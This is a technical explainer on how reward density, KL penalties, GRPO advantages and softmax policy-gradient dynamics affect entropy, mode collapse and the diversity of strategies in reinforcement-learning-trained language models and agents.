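# Reward density, behavioral diversity and mode collapse in trained agents

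## Reward density and the kinds of diversity

Reinforcement learning trains agents such as game players, robots and language models by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Designers must decide how much reward information to give the agent, such as a single verdict after the whole attempt or a running score with many grades. Most discussion of this choice concerns the speed of learning. The choice may also affect how many different behaviors survive training, but "dense reward" and "diversity" each have several meanings.

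### One problem, two methods

A language model asked to add up the first twenty odd numbers can get the answer, 400, with algebra, since the first n odd numbers sum to n². It can also get it by describing a diagram in which each odd number is an L-shaped layer of dots and twenty layers fill a 20-by-20 square.

The model's *policy* is the probability it gives each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). The model does not store a separate setting for "method". If seven attempts in ten open with an equation and three with a grid of dots, the policy is 70% algebra and 30% diagram.

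Policy-gradient algorithms sample answers, score them and shift the model's weights accordingly. For REINFORCE, the classic version, Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, write the average shift as

g = E[ R(x) ∇ log π(x) ]

Here x is a complete answer, π(x) is its probability under the policy, R(x) is its reward, and ∇ log π(x) is the direction to move the weights to make x more likely. An answer with reward 1 moves the weights in that direction, and an answer with reward 0 adds nothing to the update.

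Much recent work on language models uses a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an *advantage*, which measures how much better it scored than the group average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model tries the odd-number sum four times, getting it right once with algebra, right once with a diagram, and wrong twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The update makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. The calculation doesn't take into account which method produced each answer.

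If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The compute used to generate the group then produces no update from the reward, a failure that *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) names in its title.

### Three things called density

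*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the literature often confounds sparse rewards with delayed ones. Work on language models has added another usage, in which a "dense" reward is one with many possible values. It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- **Reward timing** is how often reward arrives within one attempt, whether only at the end or at many steps.
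- **Reward resolution** is how finely the reward grades an attempt, from pass or fail to many distinct values.
- **Hit rate** is how often the current policy earns any reward that distinguishes its attempts. It depends on the policy and the problem as well as on the scoring rule, so it changes during training even if nobody touches the rule.

A change to training can alter one of these and leave another alone.

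| Change | Timing | Resolution | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a failed final answer | same | finer | often higher |
| A score after every reasoning step | more frequent | often finer | often higher |
| Step scores summed and paid once at the end | less frequent | same total | same for whole attempts |
| Problems better matched to the model's ability | same | same | higher |

*DeepSeekMath* uses GRPO with both kinds of reward timing. With an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, every token of an answer has the same advantage. With a process reward, a second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. If the model draws the dots correctly and then miscounts them, the miscount's advantage is just its own negative score, while the drawing's advantage is its positive score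 plus the miscount's negative one. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) describes how an environment can delay rewards without changing their total, by withholding the per-step rewards and giving their sum when the episode ends.

Xue, He and colleagues (2026) provide a fairly clean comparison of reward resolution in *OceanCoder*. They trained a language model to write simulation programs for ocean engineering. One version received 1 for a fully acceptable program and 0 for anything else. The other could also receive 0.1 for code that passed the initial checks but failed to run or deliver usable files, and 0.4 for a program that ran but failed the engineering checks. Both rewards came only after the complete program, so timing stayed fixed. Of 438 groups in the training records, 142 (32.4%) gave a usable signal under the four-level reward and 118 (26.9%) under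 pass or fail. The model solved 51.4% of test tasks at the first try with partial credit and 46.5% without it, compared with 46.8% before reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues measured accuracy but did not count how many kinds of program the model still wrote after training.

Partial credit could still affect diversity. Suppose all four attempts at the odd-number sum fail, but one of them drew the right square before miscounting. A pass-or-fail reward gives all four attempts zero, so there is no update. Partial credit gives the attempt with the drawing a higher reward than the others, so the update favors diagrams before either method has produced a correct answer.

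*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) likewise uses "dense" for a reward with finer grades. Under the binary reward it replaced, all eight answers scored zero in 18.34% of groups.

If each answer is correct with probability p, all G answers in a group receive the same binary reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, the formula in *Stable-MM-R1* (2026). With eight answers and p = 0.5, fewer than 1% of groups are useless because all their rewards match. At both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95, the figure is 66%. A model can therefore get few useful groups because a problem is too hard or because it is too easy.

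*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows what happens when the reward rule stays the same but the hit rate varies. A binary success reward raised a video model's score on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On a harder puzzle called FlowFree, the same kind of reward raised the score only from 2.4% to 2.5%. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the scoring rule fixed and raised the hit rate by training on problems where the predicted chance of success was closest to one half. Accuracy improved by 1.7 percentage points on one small model and 0.8 on another for the same number of generated tokens.

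Hints can also raise the hit rate, but they can affect diversity. Kim and Barke give an example of a task with two correct answers, which the model gives with probabilities 0.01 and 0.04. Guided sampling changes these to 0.10 and 0.02. The share of answers that earn reward rises from 5% to 12%, which in groups of eight would raise the share of informative groups from about 34% to 64%. But unless the trainer corrects for the guidance, the formerly rarer answer counts as if its reward were 10 and the other as if its reward were 0.5, so the sampling method creates a twentyfold preference between answers that the verifier scored equally.

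In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) find that spatial sparsity slows learning much more than temporal sparsity in a model simple enough to solve on paper. An agent picks a sequence of velocities and earns most of its reward by ending close to a target. "Spatial sparsity" means that few actions earn high reward, which lowers the hit rate, and "temporal sparsity" means that most reward depends on where the agent ends up. Learning time grows exponentially with the initial distance from the target. By their formula, an agent that starts five target-widths away needs more than fifty times as long as one that starts four away. The number of time steps has no comparable effect, because late reward only adds a shorter phase in which the agent straightens its path after learning to reach the target. The result concerns only learning speed,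 since the model fixes the agent's exploration noise and the agent therefore cannot stop exploring.

### Levels at which behavior can vary

Suppose that after training the model always answers 400. Its behavior may still vary in several ways, and diversity can fall in one without falling in another.

The shallowest kind of diversity is in wording. A hundred algebraic solutions may have no sentence in common and still use the same method. A *strategy* is a group of attempts that solve a task by the same method, whatever their wording or small variations. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) measured diversity both in the wording of solutions and in the computations they carried out, and found that more diversity in wording often did not mean more diversity in computation.

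Diversity across tasks is different from diversity within a task. A model might use diagrams for sums, algebra for geometry and brute-force enumeration for counting problems, which gives it three strategies overall but only one per task. Another model might switch between algebra and diagrams on every task, which gives it two strategies per task but only two overall. Training can also narrow the set of problems that a model solves. Kim and Barke found that when a model starts with few successes, concentrated on a few problems, ordinary training collapses toward those problems.

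Diversity can also exist between training runs. If two runs start from the same model with different random seeds, one may end up using only algebra and the other only diagrams. The pair then retains both methods even though each model is narrow. Researchers cannot detect this diversity if they train only one model per condition.

Opinions and values are the level furthest from the reward. There is no answer key for whether a town should spend a surplus on a park or on paying down debt, and a reward for correct sums never scores a model's reply to that question. But the same weights produce both the sums and the opinions, so training on sums could still affect the opinions. Whether it does is an empirical question that evidence about wording or mathematical strategies cannot settle.

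### Entropy, collapse and pass@k

*Policy entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. For a single choice it is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the available actions. In base 2, the entropy is 1 bit if the model chooses algebra or diagram with equal probability, 0.47 bits if it chooses algebra 90% of the time, and 0.08 bits at 99%. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) treats 2^H as the effective number of equally likely choices, which is 2, 1.38 and 1.06 in these three cases.

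For a language model, researchers usually average the entropy of the next-token distribution over all the tokens in many answers, as in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026). This average combines every choice of word with the rare choices of method, which is one reason to doubt that it measures diversity well.

*Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall of policy entropy toward zero during training. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, describe it as probability concentrating on a limited part of the vocabulary. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports that entropy drops sharply early in training, across many runs, when the trainer does nothing to maintain it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one search agent's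 entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

*Mode collapse* occurs when an agent's output concentrates on one or a few of several comparably good outcomes. A drop in entropy alone does not identify it. A policy loses one bit of entropy when it goes from half right and half wrong to always right, and also when it goes from an even split between two sound methods to using only one, but only the second change is mode collapse. Some tests avoid this ambiguity by asking questions with no best answer, so correctness cannot explain why a model repeats itself. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), for example, uses prompts such as "Name a color", each in a fresh conversation.

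The other common measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With success probability p on a problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@10 of 40%. In practice p is unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that plugging in the observed success rate gives too low a figure on average, and derives an unbiased estimate from n samples of which c are correct:

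1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct answers out of ten, this puts pass@5 at 78%, while the plug-in figure is 67%.

Averaged over many problems, pass@k can distinguish models that have the same success rate on a single try. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each try. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@8 scores are 50% and 99.6%. Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve within k tries, but not the variety of methods it uses. A model that always uses algebra gets the same score as one that alternates between algebra and diagrams if their success rates on each problem match.

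### Populations and policies

Researchers who study evolution, in organisms or in computer programs, have an older vocabulary for the loss of variety. A *population* is a set of individuals, each with its own heritable makeup. *Fitness* measures how well an individual does, *selection* lets fitter individuals leave more offspring, and *mutation* introduces random changes when individuals reproduce. *Selection pressure* is how strongly selection favors fitter individuals. *Drift* is the change over time in variants' shares of the population due to chance differences in who reproduces, and it occurs even among equally fit variants. *Premature convergence* occurs when a population becomes nearly uniform before the search has found the best solutions.

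The training loop in *DeepSeekMath* can be described in evolutionary terms. The group of sampled answers corresponds to the population, reward to fitness, the policy update to selection, and the randomness in sampling tokens to mutation. The answers also compete. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages within a group always sum to zero, so one answer can score above average only if others score below average.

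The analogy between a population and a language model fails because they store variety differently. A population stores it in separate genomes, so if thirty of a hundred individuals use diagrams, removing one that uses algebra leaves those thirty unchanged. A language model has one shared set of weights, and a hundred answers are all sampled from it. When training reinforces one algebraic answer, it changes the probabilities of all the others, including answers to problems outside the batch. Two methods can therefore persist only as probabilities within the same network, not as separate specialists.

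Inheritance also works differently in evolution and training. A harmless mutation passes to offspring even if it doesn't help, while an unusual choice of token alters one answer and changes the weights only if an update acts on it. A population of equally fit individuals continues to drift, but a GRPO group with equal rewards produces no update, so chance can affect the weights only through groups with mixed results. Evolutionary experiments can therefore show how graded and all-or-nothing scoring affect competing variants, but not how those variants interfere with one another inside one network.

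Extinction is also less definite in a policy, because a language model seldom gives a method a probability of exactly zero. But if it uses the diagram once in a million attempts, even the groups of 64 answers in *DeepSeekMath* will almost never include a diagram for the reward to reinforce.

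## What the training objective favors at its optimum

Training can narrow a model's behavior because the objective favors a narrow policy, or because the training process misses a broader policy that would score just as well. Asking which policies would score highest if training worked perfectly helps separate these causes. This depends mostly on reward resolution, especially whether the reward gives different scores to different correct answers.

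### Reward alone

Suppose a model answers the odd-number sum correctly with algebra 30% of the time, correctly with a diagram 3% of the time, and wrongly the remaining 67%. For simplicity, we treat each method as a single answer. If only average reward matters and every correct answer earns 1, a policy that always uses algebra scores 1, and so does any mixture of algebra and diagrams. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes this objective as completely flat across all the policies that are always right, so it doesn't favor either keeping or dropping the diagram.

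Suppose a finer reward gives 1 for algebra and 0.99 for the diagram. The best policy then uses algebra every time, however small the gap. A finer reward does not always have this effect. In Xue and colleagues' ocean-engineering experiment, only failed programs received partial credit, so all fully acceptable programs still received the same reward.

These cases matter in practice because developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, according to RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

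### Reward minus a penalty for change

That penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀ is the starting model and π the policy in training,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The divergence is zero when the two models match, and it grows as π shifts probability to answers that π₀ rarely gives. The full objective is

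J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the best policy takes a few lines of algebra. First, put everything into one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ]

The terms π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution π*. The objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

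The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. So the optimum is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

or starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

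Since Z is the same for every answer, it cancels when we compare two of them:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ] × exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

With β = 0.1, the two correct answers to the odd-number sum come out as follows.

| Reward for algebra | Reward for diagram | Algebra : diagram at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 : 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.35 : 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 74 : 1 |

When two answers earn equal rewards, their ratio stays at its starting value of 0.30 to 0.03. An extra 0.2 of reward for either answer multiplies the odds in its favor by exp(2), or about 7.4. A finer reward can therefore make the outcome more or less diverse, depending on which answers the extra grades favor.

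Favoring the rarer answer helps only up to a point. A bonus of 0.23 for the diagram makes the two methods equally likely, but a bonus of 0.46 makes the diagram ten times as likely as algebra, as lopsided as the original ratio. The right bonus also depends on β. At β = 0.01, the bonus of 0.2 that nearly balanced the methods makes the diagram about 48 million times as likely as algebra. Multiplying all rewards by ten at the original β would have the same effect, because only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula.

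### Weak penalties and the direction of the KL divergence

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanation of diversity loss on this ratio. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a commonly used setting, the higher-reward answer is more than 10⁴³ times as likely at the optimum. A reward model that grades essays on a continuous scale will almost never give two good essays exactly the same score, so with a penalty this weak the optimal policy would write essentially one essay per prompt.

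To check the formula, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a toy policy with 100 possible outputs and two peaks of high reward. The peaks had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the lower one was about 6.7 times as likely as the higher one under the starting distribution. The formula predicts that the policy switches from favoring one peak to favoring the other at β ≈ 0.132. In the trained policies, the switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

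GX-Chen and colleagues also question the common belief that *reverse* KL divergence is "mode-seeking" and *forward* KL divergence is "mass-covering". The penalty above, KL(π‖π₀), is the reverse version. The forward version, KL(π₀‖π), averages over answers from the starting model, so it heavily penalizes a policy for abandoning any of them. The belief comes from fitting simple distributions to complicated ones. If a single bell curve has to approximate two separate peaks, minimizing the reverse divergence puts it on one peak, while minimizing the forward divergence stretches it over both. A distribution that can take any shape can match both peaks under either divergence.

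Using the forward divergence as a penalty on reward also leads to a different optimum:

π*(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is the constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with β = 0.1, equal rewards again give 10:1. The bonus of 0.2 for algebra gives about 72:1, much like the reverse penalty. The same bonus for the diagram overshoots, making the diagram about 5.4 times as likely as algebra. So the forward penalty does not reliably protect diversity among correct answers, though at this β it does leave more probability on wrong ones (about 6%, compared with less than 0.01% under the reverse penalty).

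An entropy bonus rewards the policy directly for spreading its probability. With a bonus of weight η, GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimum raises each starting probability to the power β/(β + η) and divides the reward by β + η instead of β. When rewards are equal and η = β, the 10:1 ratio falls to about 3.2:1. But if β and η are both small, a small gap in reward still dominates.

### Does a pass-or-fail reward forbid diversity?

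GX-Chen and colleagues list equal rewards for all correct answers as one setting that tends to produce a single-peaked optimum. A blog post, *Why does Reverse KL encourage mode collapse in RL?* (2026), goes further and concludes that dense rewards do not guarantee diversity "but binary rewards structurally forbid it".

The formula does not support the stronger claim. With equal rewards, correct answers keep their starting ratios at every value of β, as the post's own derivation shows. The optimum uses five correct methods equally often if the starting model does, and it uses one method a million times as often as another if the starting model does. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has high probability, so by their definition the optimum is not multimodal if even one correct answer starts out rare. This shows that a pass-or-fail reward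 cannot correct a lopsided starting model, but it does not show that the reward removes variety.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof relies on every answer with a nonzero starting probability keeping a nonzero probability at the optimum. This is true, but the condition holds even if an answer's probability is only one in 10⁴³.

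The ratios are between individual answers, so a strategy can end up with a smaller share than it had in the starting model. Suppose the starting model uses algebra in 70% of attempts and diagrams in 30%, and that its algebra is right 90% of the time but its diagrams only 30%. Correct algebra then makes up 63% of all attempts and correct diagrams 9%. As β approaches zero, the optimum keeps this 7:1 ratio, and the diagrams' share falls from 30% to 12.5%. If the success rates were swapped, the diagrams' share would rise to 56%. A pass-or-fail reward therefore changes the mix of methods according to how reliably the starting model carries them out, even though it never scores the methods.

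GX-Chen and colleagues asked a three-billion-parameter language model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number equally, provided the format was right. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary KL penalties ended with the model producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. At the optimum, the model would still have picked 1 and 2 in the same ratio as before training. Unless the starting model almost never chose 2, these runs ended up less diverse than the optimum, so the objective alone cannot explain the collapse.

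The same distinction applies to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective and treats the KL penalty only as a counterweight. The optimum does concentrate on the best answer when rewards differ. If the rewards are equal, however, the objective without the KL penalty is flat, so any pressure toward collapse has to come from how training moves through the tied policies.

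The formula gives the exact bonus that would make two good answers equally likely, and GX-Chen and colleagues base a training method called MARA on it.

### When the model cannot represent the ideal policy

The derivation assumed that a policy can be any distribution, but a neural network with a fixed architecture cannot represent all of them. Dymetman argues that, because of this limitation, an otherwise harmless pass-or-fail reward can push training toward narrow policies.

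As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, the distribution you get by sampling from the starting model and throwing away every wrong answer. The correct answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the starting model. But a language model writes one token at a time, so to reproduce the filtered model it would need the right probabilities at every point where correct answers diverge. Repeating one memorized answer is much easier, since the model only needs to make one token likely at each position.

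To see why this matters, compare the scores of two policies π and π′ under the penalized objective:

J(π′) − J(π) = (success rate of π′ − success rate of π) − β [ KL(π′‖π₀) − KL(π‖π₀) ]

As β shrinks, the difference in success rate outweighs any difference in how much of the starting model each policy preserves. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and closely resembles the filtered model. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. In this example, the narrow policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both at small β, but training cannot produce it if the network cannot represent it.

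Dymetman illustrates the argument with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which 9 of the 27 sequences do. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no direct information about the first token when it picks the last. Its safest option is to repeat the same token throughout.

| β | What the trained policy produces |
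|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of samples, with the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of samples |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% of samples |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% of samples |

The effective number of equally likely sequences is about 22 for the starting model, about 7 for the filtered model, and barely more than one for the policy trained with the weakest penalty.

As Dymetman stresses, the same restricted policy could have come much closer to the filtered model. But the version that best covers the correct sequences, measured by forward KL divergence, passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the starting model's 35%. The toy experiment therefore shows that a model with too little capacity gains accuracy but loses coverage, which a developer might well accept.

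It is also unclear how closely real language models resemble this case. A transformer can look back at the first token, so it would have no difficulty with this test. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple verifiers, no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered model, but predicts only qualitatively that weak penalties lead to collapse and does not guarantee it. In a further experiment, a policy that could represent the filtered model still collapsed when the penalty was weak. Starting it from a solution trained with a stronger penalty substantially reduced the collapse, which suggests that the training path is a separate cause.

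Dymetman's argument is about pass-or-fail rewards, but the comparison formula also holds for graded rewards, with average reward in place of success rate. A graded reward protects against this mechanism only if the extra grades happen to favor broader policies.

Limited capacity may also help explain why researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes losses in pass@k to the mode-seeking reverse divergence, and Dymetman reports that its forward alternatives improved both pass@1 and pass@k. GX-Chen and colleagues' result applies to an exact optimum that a flexible model can reach. If real models are more like the single bell curve fitted to two peaks, the direction could still matter.

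### Changing reward timing without changing the optimum

The results so far concern reward resolution. Reward timing is separate, because a designer can reward an agent along the way without changing which complete attempts are best. Adding rewards to guide an agent toward its goal is called *reward shaping*, and in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of it that keeps the best attempts the same.

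The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might express how promising the state is. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward equal to the change in potential. In the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, this is

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, it is simply the difference between the two potentials.

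Suppose an environment has three states, Start, Middle and Goal. The agent can go from Start straight to Goal or stop at Middle on the way. Reaching Goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, so without discounting the two routes are equally good. Suppose also that Middle has a potential of 0.5 and the other two states have a potential of 0.

| Route | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Total in both cases |
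|---|---|---|---|
| Start → Goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start → Middle → Goal | 0, then 1 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 1 |

The agent that stops at Middle now gets half its reward earlier, but the tie remains. Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the potentials along the way cancel. Only the final potential minus the initial one remains, and this difference is the same for both routes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) states that this kind of shaping always preserves the whole *set* of optimal policies, which is the property that matters for diversity. In the undiscounted example, shaping also leaves the KL-penalized optimum unchanged, because it adds the same constant to the reward of every attempt, and that constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

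Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may produce suboptimal policies, unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, if the agent gets a plain bonus of 0.2 for reaching Middle and never has to give it back, the route through Middle earns 1.2 and the direct route earns 1. Without a penalty, the best policy always goes through Middle. With a penalty of β = 0.1 and two routes that start out equally likely, it goes through Middle 88% of the time. If the agent can step back from Middle to Start, it can collect the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal. Under potential-based shaping, an agent that steps back loses the 0.5 it earned by stepping forward.

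Process rewards for language models often resemble the plain bonus. *DeepSeekMath* adds up the step scores without subtracting them later, so two solutions that reach the same correct answer can earn different totals. Replacing an outcome reward with this kind of process reward changes the timing of rewards and breaks ties between correct solutions, and either effect could explain a subsequent loss of diversity.

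Even potential-based shaping can influence which of several tied policies an agent ends up using. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this shaping produces the same updates as starting the agent with different estimates of how good its actions are. Suppose an agent in the three-state example updates its estimates after every move and usually takes the action that looks best. Its first visit to Middle raises its estimate of that route before it has seen the goal. It may then keep using that route and seldom try the direct one, although the two are still worth the same.

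## How learning and sampling noise remove diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues' model usually settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers. The objective cannot explain this, so the cause must lie in the training process. The update rule may reinforce whichever answer is already more likely, or one answer may pull ahead by chance because each update uses only a few samples. Reward density influences both effects, mainly through the way GRPO turns rewards into advantages.

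### When an update lowers entropy

A language model computes a number called a *logit* for each possible action. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

If a small update changes each logit by Δz(a), the probabilities change by

Δp(a) ≈ p(a) [ Δz(a) − mean(Δz) ]

where the mean weights each action by its probability. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, so it changes by about −Σ Δp(a) log p(a). (A second term, −Σ Δp(a), is zero because the probabilities still add up to 1.) Substituting the first expression into the second gives a covariance:

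ΔH ≈ −Cov( log p(a), Δz(a) )

Entropy therefore falls when an update raises the logits of actions that were already likely, and rises when it raises the logits of unlikely ones. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* connects this identity to rewards. Under the *natural policy gradient* algorithm, the change in an action's logit, Δz(a), equals the learning rate η times the action's advantage, so the change in entropy depends on the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage.

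Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and only one of them earns a reward of 1. For simplicity, the advantage here is the reward minus its mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Rewarded action | Advantages of the 0.6 and 0.4 actions | Covariance | Entropy after one step with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likely one | +0.4 and −0.6 | +0.097 | falls from 0.971 to 0.955 bits |
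| The unlikely one | −0.4 and +0.6 | −0.097 | rises from 0.971 to 0.983 bits |

The rise doesn't last. Once the rewarded action passes 50%, it is the likely one, and further training lowers entropy.

The ordinary policy gradient multiplies each logit change by the action's probability, so that Δz(a) = η p(a) A(a). In the two-action example, this factor roughly halves the entropy change but keeps its direction the same. With more actions, it has a much larger effect, as the next example shows.

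The paper tests this result on a seven-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, treating each complete answer as one action. The covariance and the speed of entropy loss followed similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which explains why entropy kept falling. It was smaller on harder prompts, where the model's more probable answers were less reliably correct. This suggests that training with a low hit rate removes less entropy per update, although hard and easy prompts differ in other ways too.

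The derivation assumes a separate logit for every action in every situation, but a real network computes these logits from shared weights. The covariance also doesn't show whether the model stopped making mistakes or stopped using correct methods.

### Two update rules for tied answers

Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Both correct answers receive a reward of 1, so they have the same advantage. The update rule determines whether the model keeps giving B as training continues.

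Biologists use the *replicator dynamics* to describe selection in a large population. Each type's share grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average:

dp(i)/dt = p(i) [ r(i) − mean(r) ]

For two types, subtracting their growth rates gives

d/dt log[ p(A)/p(B) ] = r(A) − r(B)

This is zero when the rewards are equal, so A and B take over from the wrong answer together and stay at 3:1.

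Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that softmax policy gradients differ from this rule by the extra factor p(i) in the logit update. The model samples A three times as often as B, so A's logit gets three times the push. If s is the total probability of a correct answer, the ratio now changes according to

d/dt log[ p(A)/p(B) ] = [ p(A) − p(B) ] (1 − s)

which is positive whenever A is ahead and some answers are still wrong. The three-answer case has an exact solution, because the sum of the logits and the quantity exp(−z(B)) − exp(−z(A)) both stay constant.

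| Correct answers | A:B, replicator | A:B, softmax | B's share of all answers, replicator | B's share of all answers, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3:1 | 3:1 | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 3:1 | 8:1 | 22.5% | 10% |
| 99% | 3:1 | 24:1 | 24.8% | 4.0% |
| 99.9% | 3:1 | 74:1 | 25.0% | 1.3% |

Under a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change these average paths, because it speeds up or slows down the changes in all three answers' probabilities by the same factor.

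*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for GRPO with any number of correct methods. A method gains ground on the other correct methods if its share of the correct answers exceeds the sum of all the squared shares, which is 0.625 when the split is 75% to 25%. The method that starts with the largest share eventually accounts for all the correct answers. Wrong answers become more evenly spread, because the same rule suppresses the most common mistakes most strongly. Random verifier errors slow both processes without changing their course, if the verifier is better than chance and errs equally often on every correct method.

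Rad and colleagues also show that the replicator rule returns if each update includes a KL penalty for moving away from the policy just before that update. The penalty discussed in the previous section instead measures distance from the original model. So two training methods with the same pass-or-fail reward can differ in whether they preserve the 3:1 ratio.

The extra factor also makes lost strategies hard to recover. For the same advantage, an action with a probability of 1% gets a logit update a hundred times smaller than it would under the replicator rule. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player wins by matching an opponent's coin. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the switch, the softmax learner has made tails so unlikely that it is slow to play it again, while a learner without the extra factor adapts much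 faster.

### How far does the collapse go?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* generalizes the softmax rule to any two outcomes i and j with advantages a(i) and a(j):

d/dt log[ p(i)/p(j) ] = p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j)

The paper concludes from this that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, even when rewards are equal. In the example above, the ratio grows without limit, but not exponentially. Exponential growth requires the ratio's logarithm to rise at a steady rate, and here that rate depends on an advantage that disappears as the policy improves. The rate starts at 0.12, peaks at about 0.14 when 60% of answers are correct, and drops to 0.009 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%.

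In the late phase, each tenfold cut in the error rate multiplies the ratio by only about 3.2. In terms of training time, the ratio grows roughly with the square root of time, or in direct proportion to time with GRPO's normalization. "Exponential" therefore fits only the early part of the path. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives a formula that shows the same slowdown in single updates. When the model samples action c, the size of the logit change is proportional to

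√( 1 − 2p(c) + Σ p(a)² )

With two actions, this falls from 0.57 when p(c) is 0.6 to 0.014 when it is 0.99.

How much diversity a model loses therefore depends on when training stops. At 90% accuracy, B still has the 10% share it started with.

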